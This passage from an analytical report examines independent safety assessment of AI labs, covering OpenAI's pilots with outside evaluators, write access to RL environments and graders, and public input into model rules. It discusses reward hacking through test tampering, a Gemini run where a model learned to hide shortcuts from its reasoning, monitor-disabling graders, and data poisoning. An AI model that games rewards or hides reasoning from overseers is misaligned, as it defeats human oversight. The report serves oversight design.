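For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data and evaluation results, records of interventions in training, and monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. It also promised researchers who could provide context, and the tools and compute for independent tests. But OpenAI could decide what to select and what counted as relevant, and within three weeks the two sides were arguing about it in public.

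*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during the talks. The talks were continuing as of December 5.

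If Meinke is right, Apollo's access doesn't suit the questions it is trying to answer. Apollo could still disprove the first claim by finding a single grader that rewards subversion, but it could not confirm the claim, because such a grader might be in a part of training it never saw. Training records would reveal little about the third claim, which concerns what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly judged the access insufficient for the claims and smaller than OpenAI had announced.

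Chen's word "initial" may matter, because a narrow start would be less worrying if OpenAI widened the access for the second stage, which covers three of the four claims. If OpenAI doesn't, Apollo will have to decide whether to continue. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work that would misrepresent its results. Apollo could report on one part of training and comply with that rule by stating clearly how little it had covered, but some readers would probably remember only that Apollo had examined OpenAI's models and found nothing.

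### What Apollo may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but may be hard to apply. Suppose Apollo finds a grader that rewards agents for disabling their monitor. The finding would embarrass OpenAI, but the grader's code is also a trade secret, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to have it removed. Readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust, as they did with much of METR's study of Anthropic. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

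Transluce says that when it disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company and can then escalate it to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't settle the dispute, Transluce can approach the committee directly. METR had no comparable appeal when Anthropic removed its best evidence. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it answers to the foundation's board, so it isn't an outside arbitrator.

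Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the same finding independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team noticed the faulty grader in March and kept using it until May, Apollo could look for proof in the training records. If the records were incomplete or outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

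Checking employees' remarks before publication makes the report more accurate, because an employee may misremember or know only part of what happened, and an evaluator may misunderstand a casual remark. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the kind of fact least likely to appear in a database, such as who knew about a problem and why nobody fixed it. A request for attestation could also reveal who had talked to Apollo, even if it named nobody.

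Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but it does less for an employee who has noticed something and wants to tell an outsider quietly.

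Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. The right lets readers learn that evidence is missing, even if they can't learn what it is. Meinke's complaint served the same purpose before Apollo had published either report. Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to settle the matter privately, but customers and legislators now know that the access is in dispute and will read the reports differently.

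### Goodfire: advice to the people who train the models

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI says their findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety.

This could give Goodfire more influence over the models than any of the other three assessors. If it noticed, halfway through a run, that a model had begun to represent tests and real work differently, it could tell the people responsible for the run the same week. They may know which environment to suspect, and they have the authority to change it. A public report on the same problem might appear months later, after OpenAI had finished training the model. Goodfire's researchers could have this effect without editing any code, as long as OpenAI's staff found their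 advice convincing.

The same closeness makes Goodfire a less independent judge. If OpenAI changes an environment on Goodfire's advice, Goodfire will partly be judging its own work when it later assesses the model. For much the same reason, financial auditors face strict limits on advising the companies they audit. The people who read Goodfire's findings also decide how useful its work is to OpenAI, so Goodfire has an incentive to find problems they can fix and to avoid questioning whether the run should continue at all.

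Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it believed it could do more good outside OpenAI. A company that turns down that much money probably cares about its mission, or at least its autonomy. But OpenAI could make another offer, and people who might one day sell their company to OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

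The work is still just as valuable, because OpenAI needs people who can spot a problem in time to correct it, and they don't have to be independent to do that. But OpenAI's announcement describes all four organisations as independent evaluators, and Goodfire is better understood as an outside adviser. A favourable opinion from it should carry less weight than one from METR or Transluce.

### Is this what Altman promised?

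In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like" access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing can work only if auditors have real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thought Altman had overpromised and the company was quietly retreating. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but he knows better than most critics what evaluators needed from the company in the summer.

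Mowshowitz was more positive. He welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilots. But he too concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented them as honouring the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's September 12 statement. Mowshowitz hoped the company would use them as a step towards fuller access.

OpenAI explained the limits by saying that access should depend on what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing the ones that mattered most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". A spokesperson said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

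This approach has some merit. A definite question makes it easier to tell whether an assessment succeeded, and a small team with access to everything could spend its first month working out where to look. Security may be another reason for restraint, because each additional person who can open a model or its training code is another target for spies, but this is a better argument for careful controls than for a narrow scope. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argued in September that placing evaluators inside a company allows deeper access under stronger security. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is far more than pilots of six weeks and four months provide.

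The greatest weakness of granting access by need is that somebody has to know the need beforehand. In May, hardly anyone would have asked an assessor to examine Artifactory, where OpenAI's agents set up their first message board. An assessor with a few checkpoints and a list of approved contacts would have had little reason to look, but an outsider reading internal discussions might have connected one team's early sightings of the board with the outage in July.

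### The terms against the Forum's minimum conditions

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter on what makes embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for independent evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed in a personal capacity.

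OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition about several evaluators. It chose four organisations with different skills, and both critics and supporters consider them credible. But the Forum also wants evaluators to share how their conclusions differ, and these four are mostly answering different questions. METR and Apollo may overlap on RL, but otherwise the four are unlikely to notice one another's mistakes.

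On independence, the Forum accepts that assessors may be paid, but objects if the payment depends on their findings or if they have other significant business with the company. Transluce easily passes because it is unpaid and keeps editorial control. Apollo's norms allow it to charge a fair market price, but forbid fees that depend on the result and grants or investments from companies it evaluates. They also bar employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire is the doubtful case, for the reasons above. People also move between these organisations. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. The company's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, presumably to limit the influence of such moves.

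The publication terms fall short of what the Forum asks for, which is that redactions be permitted only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and the ban on results about internal-only models covers whole findings, even when the details are harmless. Transluce's direct line to the Safety and Security Committee does partly meet the Forum's demand for prompt and unfiltered communication with boards.

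Protection from retaliation is hard to provide in a short pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access next time or choosing another assessor. Transluce would then lose the chance to finish the work, though it would lose no fee. The pilots most clearly fail the access condition, since they give nobody the access of a senior employee.

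Apollo has its own principles for embedded evaluations. Even before the December dispute, it had said that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The title of its announcement is suitably cautious, calling the work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Apollo and Transluce presumably accepted less than they wanted because the alternative was to stay outside. That was probably the right choice for a first attempt, provided they are willing to leave if the second is no better.

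### Who can delay what

Under the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described, none of the four can delay a training run or a release. METR can choose which parts of OpenAI's largest run to investigate, but it can't stop the run. Apollo can report that training rewarded subversion, but OpenAI could keep using the same environments. The parties haven't announced any duty to respond in writing to findings. Transluce can take a complaint to the Safety and Security Committee, but the committee would decide whether to intervene.

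OpenAI, by contrast, can make the assessors wait to publish. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors. They include time to fix problems before findings are published, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers follow a similar custom, so that criminals don't learn about a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. The custom may work well here too, because OpenAI would have a deadline for correcting a grader or strengthening a safeguard. But if Apollo concluded that a model had learned during training to deceive its developers, OpenAI might need months to retrain it, and the public would want to know before then.

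OpenAI can also release a new model without waiting for the assessors to report. Transluce's six weeks will end around mid-January, and Apollo's four months would run into March if counted from the announcement.

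## Write access: how an outsider could change code and RL environments

No AI lab has announced an agreement that lets an outside safety organisation change its code, training data or RL environments. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI read, test, interview and report. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak to employees. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests but not rewrite them, and Goodfire will only advise the people who train the models.

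METR's position at Anthropic is slightly less clear. Employees of software companies can often propose changes to code that another team maintains, but neither organisation has said whether METR's employee-like access includes this. The answer may not matter much for small corrections. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. An evaluator who noticed a faulty grader could presumably tell the engineer responsible, who could fix it the same afternoon.

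Some outsiders write material that labs train on. Members of the public have helped draft rules for a model's behaviour, but commercial suppliers contribute far more, and their work goes into the RL environments themselves.

### Commercial suppliers of RL environments

The company Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, bankers and software engineers to build training material for AI. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, described the business in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Foody divides an environment into a world, which contains the documents and messages of a realistic project; apps, which are working copies of programs such as Microsoft 365; and tasks, each with a prompt and a grader.

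To build one legal environment, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on. They outlined the emails, messages and files such a project would produce, and AI helped fill them in. One task asks the agent to compare two companies' maximum liability under an oil and petroleum law, using everything in the files. The lawyers also wrote the rubric, a list of criteria a good answer has to meet.

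Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. Foody said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, at prices from $50 to $10,000 per task. At $2,000, a price he mentioned for legal tasks, 50,000 would cost $100 million. The tasks can change a model considerably. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1,800 of them, using about $500,000 of computing power, and its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody was selling the product when he gave these figures, but labs are unlikely to spend so much on environments that have no effect.

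Suppliers therefore shape what models learn, but they can't put anything into a training run on their own. The lab specifies what it wants, tests what it receives, and decides what to use. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, wrote that researchers throw away environments that teach a model the wrong things, sometimes after those environments have ruined a training run. In one example, a simulated sales system returns out-of-date records. The agent makes a sensible decision based on them, loses reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer-service agent earns its reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so it learns to mark tickets resolved without solving the customer's problem.

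Suppliers have some reason to prevent such mistakes, since a lab can switch to another supplier. Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses software and people to check that the scores make sense. But customers mostly pay for higher capability, and a supplier may not look for a flaw that raises the model's scores. Mercor also sells some ready-made datasets to several customers, so a mistake in one could affect more than one lab.

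So labs already have a way to accept bulk training material from outsiders without giving up control of training. A safety organisation could submit a corrected grader in much the same way, but no lab has announced that it will accept one.

### Five grades of permission

Write access can mean anything from suggesting a correction to controlling part of the system. The table shows what an outsider with each level of access could do about a grader that rewards cheating.

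| Permission | What the outsider could do | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Point out the flaw beside the faulty line of code | Ignore the comment |
| Propose a change | Write a corrected grader and submit it | Reject it or never answer |
| Act as required reviewer | Refuse to approve other people's changes to the grader | Replace the reviewer or use a different grader |
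| Merge directly | Put the correction into the shared code without anyone's approval | Undo the correction or leave the environment out of training |
| Own a component | Write and control one part, such as a private test set | Stop using that part |

A comment is a short memo, but it reaches the engineer who can act on it while the file is open. Proposing a change gives the outsider more influence, because the outsider writes the fix and the engineer can run it at once. A busy team might put off a complaint for weeks but accept a finished correction in an hour, though it remains free to refuse either.

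An outsider who could merge changes without approval would have more freedom than many of the lab's own engineers. Careful software companies require a second person to approve each change, since even good programmers miss their own mistakes. There seems to be little reason for a lab to relax that rule for an outsider.

Owning a private test set is more promising. Cotra observes that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A company can't train on questions it has never seen, so an outsider could write a set of tasks, run them on a checkpoint and return only the scores. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the questions will pass through the company's logs. The company would have to keep those logs out of its training data, and the outsider would need to replace the questions from time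 to time. Repeated use also weakens the test, because a company that chooses between dozens of checkpoints by their scores will gradually select for models that do well on those particular questions.

### How a required reviewer blocks a change

GitHub is a widely used service for storing and reviewing code. Its documentation describes a feature that could give an outsider a veto over one part of a lab's code. The lab lists "code owners" in a file, where each line names a folder or type of file and the people responsible for it. An administrator then requires the owners' approval for changes to the main version of the code. If an engineer proposes a change in the graders folder, GitHub requests a review from the folder's owner and won't merge the change until the owner approves it. Labs may use other systems, but the principle is the same.

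An outsider who owned the graders folder could stop an engineer from, say, removing a penalty for cheating. However, the details of the setup determine how much this veto is worth:

- When a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. If the company listed an employee next to the outsider, the employee could approve every change and the outsider would have no veto at all.
- Somebody has to own the list of owners too. Otherwise an engineer could propose removing the outsider from it, and a colleague could approve.
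- Administrators can bypass the rule unless the company switches that option off, and they can switch it back on.
- The rule covers particular locations in the code. An engineer could copy the grader into another folder, change it there and train on the copy.

GitHub also requires code owners to have write access to the repository. Branch protection can stop them from changing the main branch directly, but an outsider who was made a code owner could still do more than review changes.

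A required reviewer can therefore hold up ordinary engineers but not a management that has decided to go ahead. To make the veto more reliable, the company could promise in writing not to bypass it, and the system could alert the outsider whenever someone changes the list of owners or uses an administrator's override. The company could still break its promise, but doing so secretly would be difficult.

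Even a reliable veto over the grader would not give an outsider control over what the model trains on. The training run's configuration specifies which environments to use, in which versions, and how often. A lab could leave the outsider's corrected grader in place but set that environment's frequency to zero, and the outsider would need read access to the configuration to notice.

### A worked example: penalising an agent that tampers with tests

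In a hypothetical coding environment, an agent has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The agent passes 30% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it tampers with the tests. Tampering therefore has a higher average reward (0.9 versus 0.3), so RL will make it more common. The harm can spread beyond this environment, since models that learn to cheat on coding tasks sometimes misbehave in other ways, such as attempting sabotage.

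An outsider writes a check that catches tampering with probability *d*. When the check catches the agent, the grader pays −1, whether or not the program passed. Tampering now earns, on average,

0.9(1 − *d*) − *d* = 0.9 − 1.9*d*.

Honest work pays better once 0.9 − 1.9*d* is less than 0.3, which happens when *d* exceeds 0.6/1.9, or about 0.32.

| Share of tampering that the check catches | Average reward for tampering | Average reward for honest work |
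|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 32% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0.30 |

A check that misses two-thirds of the cheating can therefore be just good enough, in large part because detected tampering scores −1. If it scored 0 instead, the check would have to catch more than two-thirds of it. A penalty of −5 would lower the threshold to about 10%, but it would also make false alarms much more damaging. If the check wrongly flagged 6% of honest attempts, honest work would score slightly below zero on average, and the agent would do better by not trying. The threshold also depends on how hard the task is. If honest work almost never succeeds, as with the hacking tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the summer's break-ins, the check has to catch about 47% of tampering before giving up scores better than cheating.

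The outsider first submits a **proposal** containing the new code and a short explanation. The company's security team can refuse to give the outsider an account, and the team that maintains the environment can close the proposal without discussing it. If the outsider has a right to propose changes but the company has no duty to respond, the process may end there.

The system then runs **automated tests** of the new grader on 200 stored attempts that people have already labelled, 100 honest and 100 tampered with. Suppose the grader flags 60 of the tampered attempts and 3 of the honest ones. Tampering would now earn −0.24 on average, and honest work about 0.26. If the grader crashed or flagged too many honest attempts, the system would block the merge. Employees set the standard for passing these tests and could make it impossibly high, but they would have to do so in writing.

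An engineer from the environment team then **reviews** the change and can reject it or ask for a better version. If the folder has a required reviewer, that person can refuse it as well. A good reviewer would ask what the 40 missed cases had in common. Suppose all 60 detected attempts edited the test files, while the other 40 altered the program that runs the tests. On average, the check catches 60% of tampering, well above the threshold. But an agent that always altered that program would never lose a point and would still earn 0.9. Training would probably shift the agent from editing the test files to altering the program.

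The team therefore needs a small **comparison training run**. Researchers train two copies of the same modest-sized model on the same tasks, one with the old grader and one with the new. Someone then reads a sample of attempts from each and counts every kind of cheating, including kinds the new check can't detect. The research lead who controls the chips can refuse to run the comparison. A refusal may be reasonable, since chips are scarce, but it shouldn't become a routine way to reject outsiders' proposals. A lab could avoid this by reserving a fixed amount of computing power for testing such proposals.

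If the comparison goes well, an engineer with the necessary permission can **merge** the correction or refuse it. The leader of a large training run can also refuse to use it, and may prefer to stay on an older version of the code until the run ends, because changing a grader halfway through makes results harder to interpret. The correction could then be in the shared code for months before any important model trained on it.

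**Logging** starts with the merge, when the code system records who wrote, approved and merged the change. The training system should then record every penalty the new grader gives. The lab can refuse to show the outsider these logs, and without them the outsider couldn't tell whether the grader was working or whether the lab was using it at all.

Finally, the lab needs a way to undo the change (a **rollback**). If an engineer on duty notices at 3 a.m. that the grader is punishing nearly every honest attempt, they should be able to restore the old version immediately. But a rollback is also a change to the grader, so under GitHub's rules it would normally need the required reviewer's approval. The lab would want an exception for emergencies. A sensible one would let the engineer go ahead, notify the outsider at once, and require the team, within, say, a week, to either repair the check or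 explain in writing why it is abandoning it. An outsider who can only propose changes could object to the rollback but not prevent it.

### Google's misapplied penalty

A company's own researchers can also make a change to training that backfires. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts in the model's work, but it accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by no longer mentioning shortcuts there.

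*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's safety report. During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who searched the reasoning for those words would have thought the problem was disappearing. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over training. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

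This was a small run that Google did not use for any production model, so the size of the effect might differ in a large one. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. A small comparison run like this can reveal a mistake before it affects an important model.

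The outsider in the invented example could easily make the same mistake. An agent that is about to tamper with its tests often writes that it will, so the simplest check would search its reasoning for such statements. The check might catch 60% of tampering on the first day, but the rate might fall to 20% as the agent learned to leave the statements out. Tampering would then earn 0.52, again more than honest work, and the lab would have an agent that cheats without leaving a record of it. Apollo is trying to establish whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion, and a well-meaning correction like this one would make it less likely that OpenAI could.

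### Objections to letting outsiders in

Labs worry about leaks, with some reason, since a small nonprofit may be easier to attack than a large company. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

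Still, the outsider in the example can correct the grader without access to the model's weights or the company's training methods. They need only the task, the grader and a sample of attempts, which the lab could provide in a secure, on-site environment like the one OpenAI has planned for its assessors.

Sabotage is harder to rule out, because a very small change can be enough. Researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred altered documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and that larger models did not need proportionally more of them. A single line in a grader might do similar damage by rewarding some rare action that nobody tests for. Labs already accept this risk from their own employees, and from suppliers who sell them tens of thousands of tasks written by many contractors the lab has never met. An evaluator whose proposals go through review, a comparison run and a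 permanent log is probably not the weakest point in the system. This argument does not cover direct merging, which would let a dishonest outsider make a change before anyone reviewed it.

If the new check contained an error that ruined several weeks of training, a nonprofit like METR could hardly compensate the lab. Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades because they rely on free, open-source code whose licences normally disclaim any liability. A company that uses such code tests it first and accepts the risk. A lab could treat an evaluator's proposal the same way, provided that an employee approves it. A required reviewer needs a different protection, because a refusal may also cost the lab money. Under the agreement, the reviewer should owe nothing for a refusal made in good faith.

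Outsiders are probably most useful for finding flaws that the lab has less reason to look for, such as a grader that makes the model better at its job but also teaches it to conceal what it did. The team may never look for such a flaw because it doesn't lower benchmark scores. Some engineers would also object that outsiders don't know enough. The people who built the environments understand them better and already have a strong incentive to fix any flaw that makes the model less capable, so a visitor might spend a month learning the system only to report problems the team knew about. Much of this is true, but members of a team can share blind spots, and companies with excellent security staff still pay outsiders to attack their systems. Google's error shows that insiders can misjudge a change too.

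### Separating those who edit from those who judge

A basic rule of financial auditing is that auditors must not check their own work. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from keeping the books or designing the financial information systems of the public companies they audit. An auditor who had designed a system would be reluctant to report that it was faulty.

Goodfire's advice to OpenAI already creates a mild form of this conflict, and write access would make it worse. Suppose METR wrote the tampering check and a year later had to assess whether the lab's training rewarded cheating. Even honest staff at METR might assume too quickly that the check still caught 60% of tampering, or be slow to tell the public that METR's correction had taught the model to cheat in a new way.

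Some contributions create more of a conflict than others. A financial auditor may point out a mistake in the accounts and suggest a correction, as long as the company's managers decide and take responsibility. By analogy, an evaluator could comment on a grader with little conflict. Writing the replacement is more doubtful, and merging it would clearly go too far. The required reviewer may have a greater conflict than someone who wrote one correction, because after a year of approving every change to the graders folder, the reviewer couldn't criticise any grader in it without admitting to having approved it.

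A lab could avoid most of these problems by having different organisations do the editing and the judging. The editor would propose changes and perhaps act as a required reviewer. The judge would have read access only and would publish its opinion of the finished model and the training process, including the editor's changes. The lab could pay the editor like any other contractor, because nobody would rely on it for an independent verdict. The judge would need the stricter rules on money and conflicts of interest that evaluators already try to follow. A cool-off period like those in OpenAI's protocols could apply to anyone who moved from editing to judging.

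But few people can do either job well, so a rule that doubled the number of organisations in each lab could leave both jobs half done. One way round the shortage would be for an organisation to edit at one lab and judge at another, much as accounting firms audit one company and advise a different one. However, the organisation would then know in detail how two competitors train their models, and both labs would need to trust it not to pass one's ideas to the other.

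A private test set should belong to the judges, and the editors shouldn't see it. An editor who knew the questions might write environments that prepared the model for them, even unintentionally, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

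## Public input into the rules that models are trained on

Labs write down how they want their models to behave and use that text in training, so outsiders can also influence training through the text, without proposing code changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public what the text should include.

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, uses written principles to change how a model behaves. The company writes a list of these principles, called a constitution, with entries such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model first criticises and rewrites some of its own answers using the principles, and trains on the improved versions. It then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a given principle. The company uses these choices to train a scoring program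 that grades the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

If a user asks whether the moon landing was faked, a judge applying a principle against condescension might prefer a polite refusal, while one applying a principle of objectivity would probably prefer an answer that explains the evidence. Changing the principle therefore changes the scores, and over many examples it can change how the model answers.

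### Anthropic's experiment with 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, to train a language model on principles collected from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believed it was the first of its kind. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race.

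Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave, but the software found two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other.

The researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus" (GAC), which multiplies the level of agreement in the two groups:

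GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have the support of about three-quarters of all participants but score only 0.45. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the process as a step towards more democratic alignment but also as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects minorities better than majority rule would, but only those that vote differently enough to form a group. Deaf users, for example, would probably be scattered across both groups and so would not get this protection.

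There were also too few votes to justify a cutoff with three decimal places. The 275 statements that survived moderation received at most about 140 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. The measured agreement in that group could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, so some of the close cases were probably settled by chance.

Participants had no control over several other choices that affected the result:

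| Step | What the organisers decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | To include only Americans who had some familiarity with generative AI | Left out people who may be affected by AI without having followed it |
| Examples | To start the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven based on Anthropic's principles | Showed the first participants what a suitable statement looked like |
| Moderation | To remove duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet | Excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" |
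| Selection | To keep 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution contained | Dropped some statements that most participants liked |
| Wording | To merge similar statements and rewrite them as instructions | Gave repeated ideas no extra weight |
| Conflicts | To include each principle separately, with no order of priority | Left the model to settle conflicts between them |
| Training | To use the same harmful prompts for both constitutions | May have given the public's principles fewer relevant examples |
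| Use | Whether to put any of the results into a product | Left Anthropic free to ignore all of them |

Most of these choices were reasonable, and the researchers published their data and code so others could check them. Several people merged the statements independently and then reconciled their versions, which limited any one person's influence. But they all worked on the project, and no participant approved the final text.

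About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than bad.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model and the other model scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who compared them in conversation noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It reflected the opinions of every American political group less well, by two or three percentage points, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. It was more likely to answer controversial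 questions that had a factual answer. For example, when asked about the moon landing, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. A participant who had written a sentence about disability could see that the public model was less biased but could not tell whether that sentence was the reason.

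Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. In the 2024 model card for Claude 3, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The experiment therefore influenced a commercial model, but Anthropic chose which idea to adopt.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI first published its written rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. The document contains hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI uses the text to guide training and design tests, but training can lag behind it or accidentally teach something else. A new sentence in the Spec therefore changes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the models may not follow it for some time.

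Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The public can send comments through feedback forms. OpenAI also said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies gathering opinions from about 1,000 people had informed some of that February's changes.

A more elaborate exercise followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, in their own language if they wished. They did not review the Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

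The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, but the figure appears to count pairs of answers, in which case a random ranking would agree about half the time. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The high agreement may partly reflect the model's ability to predict what people like.

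Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a researcher read the responses and drafted new wording, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported it. In the second, a reasoning model looked for patterns, wrote proposals and tested which ones brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The second method can handle far more responses, but it missed some subtleties. In one conversation, only the researcher recognised that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

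OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences. It rejected a proposal on political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of targeting, and it deferred a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI released a new version of the Spec on September 12, and its *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with several improvements.

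The reasons for refusing were fairly good. A participant who sees one persuasive political message may find it harmless, but a campaign could use the same permission to send a different message to each of a million voters. OpenAI admitted that its survey asked people to judge answers in isolation, so that they judged answers about erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. That is a good reason not to follow such a survey automatically, but OpenAI itself designed the survey without this context.

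OpenAI also never asked the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It said that the more authority a rule had in the Spec, the less likely it would be to adopt a change to that rule, so the public had the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

### The October 2026 revision

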